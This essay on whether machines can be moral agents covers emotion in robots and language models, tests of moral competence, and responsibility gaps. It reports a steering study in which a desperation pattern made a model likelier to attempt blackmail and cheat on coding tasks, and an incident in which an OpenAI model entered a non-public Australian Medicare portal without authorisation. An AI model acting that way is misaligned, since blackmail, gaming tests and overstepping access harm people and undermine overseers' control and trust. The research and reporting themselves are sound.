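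Their paper is an outline, so it contains no evidence that a complete robot of this kind would behave well. The definition of shame is also too narrow. People are ashamed of things nobody will ever find out about, but a robot that only expected blame would have no reason to leave the toy alone once the mother had gone out. Smith explained this in humans by saying that they learn to imagine an impartial spectator who is always there, and Balkenius and colleagues similarly want robots to internalise other people's reactions.

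They write that such robots could "feel guilt, shame and pride". The model supports only the weaker claim that the robots could have states that arise for similar reasons and affect behaviour in similar ways. The -0.3 is only a number, and nothing in the model makes it unpleasant.

### Emotion inside language models

Nobody designed language models to have states like these, but researchers have begun to find something similar in them. They usually give a model many texts that involve a particular emotion and record the activity inside the network. If sadness produces a characteristic pattern, they can add or suppress that pattern while the model is working on something else and see what changes. This "steering" shows whether the model uses the pattern or merely contains it.

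In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how language models infer a writer's emotions from text. Psychologists think emotions depend on how people appraise events, for example whether they blame themselves or someone else. When the researchers altered a model's internal representations of these appraisals, the emotion it inferred changed in roughly the way psychologists would predict. This is good evidence that the models do more than match keywords, but it concerns only their understanding of people's emotions.

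In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt particular emotions. They then extracted the pattern of activity inside the model associated with each emotion. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm made both less likely. Sometimes the model cheated more even when its text did not sound desperate.

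The patterns therefore affect what the model does, as shame would in the robot. The researchers call them "functional emotions" and say that their results do not show whether the model feels anything. They also found that the patterns mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood. A novelist who writes a desperate character also represents desperation without being desperate. The comparison is imperfect because the patterns can lead the model itself to blackmail someone, and writing a desperate character does not usually affect a novelist's conduct in that way.

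### The evidence on AI sentience

If moral judgement needs felt emotion, we need to know whether any machine feels emotion. A model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence, because developers can train it to claim or deny them.

Researchers therefore tend to look at how systems work inside. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for example, Butlin, Long and colleagues listed properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked the AI systems of the time for them. They found no strong candidates for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

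One of the theories on their list is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It describes the mind as a collection of specialised processes that mostly work separately. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited room and becomes available to all the processes at once. When you notice a smell of burning, for instance, you can talk about it, remember it and get up to check the oven.

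Work by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026 on a workspace-like structure belongs to this line of research. People who accept global workspace theory should treat such a structure as some evidence of consciousness if it does what the theory describes, but it should not change the minds of those who think consciousness requires a living body.

Véliz requires pleasure and pain, so a workspace would not fully meet her requirement even if the theory is right. A system could make the news of the deleted photographs available to all its parts without any of it being unpleasant. The functional emotions push the model towards some actions and away from others, as pleasure and pain do, but that doesn't make them conscious. A system with both a workspace and functional emotions would be a more serious candidate for feeling pleasure and pain than a system with only one of them, particularly if the emotion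 patterns entered the workspace and the model could report them accurately. Even then, this would not prove that the system felt anything.

### What would favour each side

The human evidence that would help Véliz most would come from a larger group of people like Anderson's two patients. If children who lacked social emotions from the start never learned to recognise unfamiliar wrongs, however intelligent and well taught they were, feeling would seem necessary for learning what morality is about. If some of them learned another way, and could explain what was wrong with a new kind of cruelty, Semler's position would be more plausible. Better tests of psychopaths would also help, as long as researchers asked participants for their own views and used cases whose usual verdict the participants couldn't guess.

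Language models also allow an experiment that would be unethical on people. Researchers could suppress every emotion pattern they can find in a model, then check whether it still recognises unfamiliar wrongs and still refuses to commit them. If it recognised them but stopped refusing, emotion-like states would seem to matter for the model's conduct but not its judgement, much as in the patients with prefrontal damage. If it also stopped recognising them, the states would matter for judgement too.

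Neither result would show whether the model had ever felt the states. If the model did badly without them, Véliz could say that real feelings would work better than imitations, and Semler could say that the model had only lost information. We could use the experiment to decide between their views only if we already had a way to tell which machines feel something.

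## How to tell a response to moral reasons from a copied verdict

The second disagreement is about moral reasons. Véliz, Semler and Gudmunsen all expect a moral agent to respond to them, while Floridi and Sanders's criteria don't mention them. Agreement with human raters can't settle whether a machine responds to moral reasons, because it could give the same verdict by copying. If two pupils both write 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, one may have copied from the other. A teacher can find out by asking each for 7 × 9.

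Moral performance means giving the right verdict, and moral competence means giving it because of the features that make it right. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities drew this distinction in a 2026 article in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes their proposals with the help of a co-author, the philosopher Joshua May.

People can also perform well without moral competence. The historian Thomas Macaulay joked that the Puritans hated bear-baiting because the spectators enjoyed it, not because it hurt the bear. If he was right, they reached the correct verdict for a bad reason.

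Agreement scores such as Delphi's 92.8% measure performance, as do studies like *A moral Turing test*, in which people had to say whether a moral judgement came from an AI or a human.

### Sensitivity and stability

The teacher's method also works for moral verdicts. *Sensitivity* is the share of morally relevant changes to a case that change the verdict as they should. *Stability* is the share of irrelevant changes that leave the verdict unchanged.

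Suppose it is wrong for Tom to tell his wife he is working late when he isn't. It becomes acceptable if he is out arranging her surprise party, but whether he says it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. (UAB Reporter gives similar examples.) A tester writes 10 relevant changes, each of which should turn "wrong" into "acceptable", and 20 irrelevant ones. The numbers in the table are invented.

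| System | Sensitivity | Stability | Correct verdicts on all 30 changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually responds to the right features | 80% (8 of 10) | 90% (18 of 20) | 87% |
| Always outputs "wrong" | 0% (0 of 10) | 100% (20 of 20) | 67% |
| Outputs "acceptable" after any change | 100% (10 of 10) | 0% (0 of 20) | 33% |
| Tosses a coin (average result) | 50% (5 of 10) | 50% (10 of 20) | 50% |

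The system that always outputs "wrong" never changes its verdict, so it has perfect stability and no sensitivity. Its agreement is 67% only because the tester wrote twice as many irrelevant changes as relevant ones. With 90 irrelevant changes and 10 relevant ones, it would have scored 90%. But its sensitivity and stability average 50% either way, the same as the coin's.

A tester also has to make a moral judgement about which changes are relevant. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two older OpenAI models about the trolley and footbridge dilemmas 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised diverting the trolley in 41.5% of its answers and never advised pushing the man. The figures for o1-mini were 99.2% and 40.1%. Both models showed some sensitivity if pushing someone is worse than diverting a trolley, but both were unstable if only the number of deaths matters. A test of competence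 therefore works best with changes whose relevance few people dispute.

### The emotion search agent and the mistaken majority

The Hokkaido researchers measured the emotion search agent's agreement with raters, so they have no figures for its sensitivity or stability. Its design suggests that both would be low.

If a popular comedy about car thieves led bloggers to write cheerfully about stealing cars, the agent's verdict on stealing a car would move towards "good", although theft would be no better than before. Rewording the action could also change the verdict, because searches for "stealing a car" and "stealing a vehicle" would find different posts. As for sensitivity, a search for "stealing a car to get a dying man to hospital" would probably find nothing, so the agent would give no verdict.

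Bloggers' moods sometimes change for a good reason. If they learned that a building material caused cancer, they would write angrily about installing it, and the agent's verdict would move in the right direction. But a false rumour that made them equally angry would change the verdict just as much.

In Elizabethan London, crowds paid to watch bear-baiting, in which dogs attacked a chained bear. If the spectators had kept blogs, most of their posts would have expressed joy and excitement, and the agent would probably have output "good". Today it would probably output "bad". The agent would agree with most writers both times, although the bear's suffering would be the same.

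No fact about the bear could correct the agent, which is a worse problem than crowds sometimes misbehaving. A person who responded to the bear's pain could have condemned the sport while everyone around them cheered. A tester can check for this independence by changing what most people think of an act while leaving the act alone, then changing the act while leaving opinion alone. The emotion search agent would change its verdict only when opinion changed.

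Language models learned from what people wrote, so a model trained only on Elizabethan text might approve of bear-baiting, as many Elizabethans did. But it might also have learned from that text that causing pain for fun is usually wrong, and could in principle apply this to the bear. Whether models do anything like this is a question about their sensitivity and stability, and researchers have measured stability much more than sensitivity.

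### Yes, no and the order of the options

Imagine you are on an important call when your roommate needs help. You ask a chatbot whether you should leave the call to help, and it outputs "no". You then ask whether you should stay on the call instead of helping, and it outputs "no" again, so at least one answer is bad advice.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for this in a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by comparing four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) with human participants. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their four experiments. The first presented 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The second used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and the third used everyday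 conflicts adapted from Reddit.

On the Reddit conflicts, the average gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models, which leaned towards "no", according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

The models also favoured doing nothing. They chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it required no action, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases. The 99.25% is therefore not evidence of kindness.

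The fourth experiment tested where these biases come from. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both strongly, but a version without chatbot training showed neither, nor did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Training on answers that people like may therefore have made the model's moral advice less consistent.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked a small Llama 2 model whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. When they labelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) when it gave a valid answer, regardless of who would die.

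*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and in some trials replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B. These changes separate causes of a model's answer that an ordinary yes/no test mixes together.

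Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning turned off had the largest overall bias, 0.91 on a scale where 1 means answering "no" every time. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and the order of the options for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning would pass an ordinary test, since its overall bias was only 0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Every model showed at least one bias of this kind.

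Huang also asked the models to rate each option on a numerical scale, using 24 combinations of wording and scale. The resulting position on a dilemma varied much less, by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from -1 to 1. Decisions that the models wrote in their own words mostly matched these ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. This suggests that many newer models have fairly stable moral leanings, which yes/no questions partly hide. A model with a settled verdict can therefore fail a yes/no test because of the format.

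### The same story told differently

Other researchers have kept the answer format the same and rewritten the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and used an AI model to rewrite each one in several ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that all 100 kept the main conflict. Four models, all now several generations old, then decided who was at fault.

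Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is no more than chance would produce, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of the original stories when they judged the same text three times. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict also changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original stories, although it added no information about what anyone had done.

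The models changed 8.9% of the verdicts in which they had originally blamed the other person, compared with 54% of those in which they had blamed nobody. This is less worrying than random instability, since a person might also waver when nobody is clearly at fault.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested the influence of other people's opinions. When the narrator added, for example, that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. Some of this increase could be reasonable, because those people may know things that the story leaves out. The effect is also modest compared with that on the emotion search agent, whose verdicts depend entirely on other people's reactions.

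Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, ran the test closest to what the Hokkaido programs do. They added an emotion to the description of an act without changing the act itself. In one example, someone buys a pedigree puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7.

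Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was strongest in a small model, Qwen-3-8B, whose ratings shifted by an average of +1.21 and -1.15 points across 4,678 contested situations. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted much less. Human annotators did not show the same systematic shifts.

The small models resemble the emotion search agent in that a happy word moved their verdicts towards "good" whatever the person was doing. But they did not simply count positive and negative words, since they judged acts more acceptable with remorse, a negative emotion, and less acceptable with relief. One possible reason is that remorse suggests the person cares about having done wrong, which could be relevant to their character even if it doesn't make the act any better.

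Details about who is involved can also affect a verdict when they shouldn't. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race and sex. Across 50,400 trials, every model showed significant bias.

### Why more stability is not enough

One might try to solve these problems by training models to be more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) did this by training a model on moral arguments that the model scored itself. Before training, reversing the order of two options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous cases, compared with 6.6% afterwards.

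But when each side of the same quarrel told the story in turn, the model still often sided with both, giving opposite verdicts on one quarrel. It did this in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples worked better than training, reducing the figure to 26.8% and the effect of reordering to 2.1%.

Sensitivity to moral reasons has to be tested separately. Saim and Jiang used questions that pair reasonable claims with unreasonable ones that differ by only a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A model that responds to the relevant feature should rate the first claim higher. Adding an emotion reversed the order in up to 20% of cases, so a morally irrelevant word could outweigh the fact that should have decided the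 rating.

Even this test states the important fact in the question. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that highlight the morally relevant features in advance. They propose assessing whether a model can identify those features, weigh them, link them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information. For example, a good adviser who heard that a patient had refused treatment would ask whether anyone had explained the treatment to him.

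The Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues want new questions that models can't answer from memory, because models have probably seen the standard dilemmas and a lot of commentary on them. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, which few people are likely to have written about. They would ask each question in several formats and vary the details, to measure whether a model's answers are sensitive to relevant changes and stable under irrelevant ones. They also suggest that tests may have to differ between cultures.

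Different tests for different cultures would be fair where customs differ, but they could also treat a majority's moral mistake as the right answer. An Elizabethan examiner might have considered a baited bear's pain irrelevant and marked down any system that responded to it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by the structure of a model's judgements instead of comparing them with people's. This would prevent marking by popular opinion, but a system could presumably be coherent and still cruel, so someone would still have to judge whether pain matters, and they could be wrong.

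### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Asking a model to explain its verdict, which might seem simpler than changing the case dozens of times, is useful only if the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict.

One of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples gives a reason for doubt. A man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine asks whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his final question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models switched to blaming him. Their explanations described him as paternalistic, judgemental or overstepping.

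But he had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, so his paternalism can't fully explain why the verdicts changed. A critic could reasonably think worse of someone who shows no self-doubt, but then the explanation should mention his lack of self-doubt.

How confident an explanation sounds is not a good guide either. On average, the models wrote slightly more confidently after changes in point of view, which also altered the most verdicts.

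Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 reasoning traces from models designed to deliberate before answering, and found that 45.8% included rechecking the conclusion. When a model rechecked a case under all three ways of asking, it gave the same verdict each time in only 37.9% of cases, against 76.2% when it never rechecked. Rechecking may not cause the inconsistency, since difficult cases probably lead to both, but it isn't proof of a settled judgement.

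A better test is to remove the stated reason. Suppose a model recommends talking again to a patient who refuses an antibiotic, and gives his irrational fear as the reason. The tester then makes the patient calm and well informed. If the model still recommends the same thing but now cites the drug's benefits, the fear probably wasn't decisive. It might still have been a real reason if either consideration was enough by itself, so the tester should also remove the benefits while keeping the fear, and then remove both.

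This test uses the explanation as a prediction of what would change the verdict. Researchers can also look inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did with the pattern for desperation.

People's explanations aren't always faithful either. As Saim and Jiang note, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements and that reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards. If he is right, many people give reasons that did little to produce their verdicts, yet we still treat them as moral agents. Someone who recoils from cruelty may be responding to the victim's pain even if they explain it badly. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that the verdict was copied. Changing the case and checking whether the verdict changes gives more direct evidence.

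### What passing would prove

If a future model showed high sensitivity and stability on unfamiliar cases, including ones where most people were mistaken, and its stated reasons predicted its verdicts, that would be good evidence that it could recognise moral reasons. Its verdicts would be hard to describe as copies, since it would have had nothing to copy them from. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

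Responding to moral reasons also means acting on them, so verdicts alone are not enough to test for it. A model might correctly condemn deleting someone's photographs, then delete them while freeing up space. Testers could make the same relevant and irrelevant changes to tasks that an agent carries out. If the agent spares the photographs only when they are the family's sole copies, whatever the files are called, it is responding to a morally relevant fact.

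Swoboda and Lauwaert define values by this kind of role in making choices. An honest person in a bookshop ranks stealing a book below paying for it or leaving without it, and acts on that ranking. By this standard, an agent whose conduct passed the tests would embody some moral values, whatever it felt.

Others would require more than passing these tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of moral competence that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current language models have it. One of Véliz's moral zombies would pass every test here, because by definition it behaves as a person would. Passing therefore can't show that a machine feels anything, and Véliz would deny that passing shows full reasons-responsiveness.

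Passing the test wouldn't show that the machine's goals were its own either. Developers could decide which features matter and train a model until its verdicts followed those features, even in new cases. Gudmunsen's imaginary Moral Decision Machine might also do very well on the test, yet he denies that it is responsible for its decisions because it always defers to other people.

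## Who answers when the system is wrong

The third disagreement is about whether something can be a moral agent if nobody can sensibly blame it. Floridi and Sanders think it can, but Himma and Véliz disagree. Whoever is right, programs can do harm, and the people they harm want someone to answer for it.

Suppose a company sells a companion robot that uses the emotion search agent to answer children's questions. Mia, who is nine, asks it whether she should tell her teacher that an older boy keeps hitting her. The program searches for "telling the teacher" and finds posts by people whose teacher scolded a bully after they reported the bullying. It counts the scolding as a reprimand, adds some words for fear, and outputs "bad". The robot then tells Mia, "You shouldn't tell your teacher." She keeps quiet, and the boy goes on hitting her for another month.

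### Who could be answerable

The bloggers are the easiest to excuse, because they described their own lives truthfully and had no idea that a robot would use their posts to advise a child. They would be harder to excuse if they had flooded the web with posts mocking children who tell, hoping to mislead the robot.

The Hokkaido group, which wrote the word lists, contributed a little more. It reasonably classed reprimands as negative, but its program doesn't check who was reprimanded. However, the group published the program's errors and planned an adviser that would only invite people to think again. It would share the blame if it had told the company that the program was safe for children, but hardly for publishing research.

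The case against the manufacturer is much stronger. It put a program with known errors into a child's toy and let the robot turn a count of words into an instruction. About 3% of the 2015 version's test verdicts were the opposite of the human raters'. At that rate, 10,000 robots each answering one question like Mia's a week would give about 15,600 opposite answers a year. The company could not have predicted Mia's question, but it could have predicted errors on that scale and made the robot refer any question about being hurt to an adult.

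Whether Mia's parents are answerable depends on what they knew. If the manual warned them not to let the robot give advice about safety, they should have supervised it. Mia was also a user, but nobody would blame a nine-year-old for believing the robot.

That leaves the robot, which gave the advice and is therefore accountable in Floridi's sense. But it cannot explain itself to Mia's parents or regret what happened, and scolding it would not change its next answer. The company could repair or recall it, as it would a toy with a sharp edge.

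### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would create such gaps because their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do.

People know what to expect from an ordinary product, either from the manual or from common knowledge. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down their house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this division is fair because responsibility requires control, which involves knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

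Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program the dog to gallop, and the parents who switched it on had no reason to expect that it would. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms that our usual ideas of responsibility don't cover.

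The size of the gap depends on the technology. Some programs store knowledge as explicit facts and rules, which people can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, so engineers mostly have to infer it from the network's behaviour. A system that keeps learning while people use it is even harder to check, because it may have changed since the last test.

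The emotion search agent leaves a fairly small gap by this measure. An engineer could read its word lists and the posts it found, and see that it had counted the bully's scolding as a reason against telling the teacher. If the robot had used a language model, the engineer might never have found out exactly why it gave the same advice.

Matthias considers the objection that makers often know how frequently a machine fails. He answers in a footnote that such statistics don't guarantee against errors, so they don't help settle who is responsible. He seems to dismiss the objection too quickly. A restaurant that knows it undercooks 3% of its chicken can't say which customer will fall ill, but it is still to blame for serving the chicken.

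### Deciding in advance who will answer

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly think that the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

They also argue that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. The examples in the table apply their distinctions to different versions of Mia's case.

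| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | Each team at the company took reasonable care, but nobody could foresee how the parts would interact |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain to each other what they did and why | The engineers cannot tell Mia's parents why the robot gave this advice |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | A state school supplied the robot and can only refer the parents to a private company |
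| Active responsibility | People do not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it | The designers cared only about how quickly the robot answered |

The first of these gaps existed before AI. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a disaster without anyone being clearly to blame.

One remedy is to decide beforehand who will answer for a system's mistakes. Formosa and Ryan suggest that regulation could make manufacturers or owners take full legal responsibility for self-driving cars, and discuss a compulsory tax or insurance policy to cover the risks. They compare this to dog owners, who can be legally responsible for a bite even though they don't fully control the dog.

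A scheme like this could compensate Mia's family without anyone having to prove fault. But it would not show that anyone had done wrong, and some victims want a particular person punished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that focusing on who pays could distract people from preventing the harm.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think some culpability gaps are tolerable. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and they would accept a similar risk from machines if engineers made it as low as technically possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to engineers, whose idea of reasonable risk may differ from everyone else's. A company might consider a 3% risk acceptable for a robot, but parents might not.

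Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, draw on 33 philosophy papers to advise teams that use AI agents to write software. They recommend deciding which choices an agent must refer to a person, keeping its changes small enough to review, and recording who approved what. Small changes matter because a person who signs off on thousands of lines that nobody could properly check can be blamed for the code without having real control over it.

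### Do people blame machines?

People blame machines to some extent. In a 2012 experiment, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then wrongly denied them a $20 prize. When interviewed, 65% held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average, the students held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than they would a vending machine.

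According to the review *artificial moral agents*, people who think an AI caused harm intentionally often blame the AI itself as well as its developers and the company.

An AI that seems to have a human-like mind might reduce the blame on its makers, but the evidence is mixed. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo reports that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing when they thought it had a more human-like mind. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame among everyone involved, but not when they rated each party separately. This difference makes sense because people can blame the AI more without blaming the company less, unless the total is fixed.

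Makers can also benefit when people blame users. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal accidents in which a human driver and an automated car shared control. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the car less than the human. Mia's parents might similarly get blame that belongs to the company.

Balogh worries that people could exploit a robot's supposed responsibility to escape their own, for example by hijacking a spouse's self-driving car to kill the spouse for the insurance money. The experiments provide some support for a milder version of this worry. A company that gives its robot a name and personality may make customers more likely to blame the robot, which could help the company if a jury has to divide the blame.

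### Should anyone build such agents?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason morally without a person's real-time input. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have this ability.

Some researchers say such robots are inevitable because robots already work in hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs good training but not ethics. An AI called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do.

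They think people should prevent harm by making machines safe, as manufacturers do when they put a guard on a lawn mower, and by restricting where unpredictable ones are used. The program AlphaGo is unpredictable but harmless, because it only plays the board game Go. They also doubt that machines should stop people from misusing them. A car that won't start for a driver who has been drinking could trap a woman trying to escape a violent partner.

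*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight co-authors, who don't entirely agree with each other. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, accepted that artificial moral agents are not inevitable. But he considered the call to halt their commercial development premature, because the only machines that reasoned explicitly about ethics were laboratory prototypes. That objection is now out of date, since companies sell language models that give moral advice to anyone who asks.

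Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, fully automating the task gives the machine a moral role. Corti is consistent with this, because a person still does the part that requires judgement. Susan and Michael Anderson, who built GenEth, say that ethics involves more than avoiding harm. For example, a robot looking after a child should push him over, hurting him slightly, if this stops him from running in front of a car. Formosa and Ryan similarly point out that a merely safe robot won't push you into a river, but won't try to rescue you if you fall in.

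The two sides disagree less about responsibility than one might expect. The Andersons want to blame a machine's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour, so one can build an ethical machine without excusing its makers. They also think it is wrong to make young children believe that a robot has feelings for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins similarly complain that the word "moral" encourages people to think a robot cares.

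Mia's case mostly supports the critics, because a fixed rule to involve an adult would have protected her better than an attempt at moral reasoning. But suppose she told the robot about the boy and begged it not to tell her parents. The robot would have to break her confidence or leave her in danger, and calling for a "safe" robot doesn't settle how much her wishes should count. The designers would be making a moral choice whether they decided this in advance or left it to the robot.

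### What institutions do now

The European Union's AI Act regulates some emotion detection regardless of whether the system is a moral agent. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use webcams and voice analysis to track whether call-centre staff are angry. The Act does not count pain and tiredness as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects when a pilot is tired.

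The Act gives several grounds for the ban. Emotional expression varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person, so the systems may be unreliable and lead to discrimination. Employees and pupils also have less power than the institutions that would monitor them, and may find it hard to refuse.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not those that only analyse text. It therefore doesn't cover an emotion search agent that reads blogs. It also doesn't cover Mia's robot at home. A school that used a robot to read pupils' emotions from their faces would need a medical or safety reason. Organisations that supply or use a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

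In a case in Australia, an AI model took a harmful action that nobody had chosen in advance. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the model had trouble finding the data and entered, without authorisation, non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, opened internal files and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed medical records.

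OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

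Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected by an incident even before it fully understood what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The federal government is considering whether to make reporting such incidents mandatory and whether the Medicare breach broke Australian law.

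This looks like the kind of case Matthias had in mind, since OpenAI had not told the model to enter the portal. Yet the committee easily found someone to question. The company had run the model, and its staff had decided when and how to tell Australia, so there was no responsibility gap for the delay. It is less clear whether any individual was to blame for the breach itself, which Kwon called accidental. A company can therefore answer for a harm even if nobody in it deserves blame for causing it.

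The hearing does not settle whether the model was a moral agent, because someone else may have to answer for an act whether or not a moral agent committed it. OpenAI would probably also have had to answer if an employee had broken into the portal, and the employee would certainly have been a moral agent. Dog owners answer for their dogs, which most people don't consider moral agents.

The committee could also have questioned the employee and judged whether their reasons excused them. It could have asked the model the same questions, but the model's explanation might not have reflected how it produced its output, and Véliz would still ask whether the model cared.

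Changing the law would not settle the matter either. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering a form of "electronic personhood" for robots. If Mia's robot had this status and its own insurance, her parents could perhaps claim compensation from it directly, but they would still have no reason to think it could understand why its advice was wrong.
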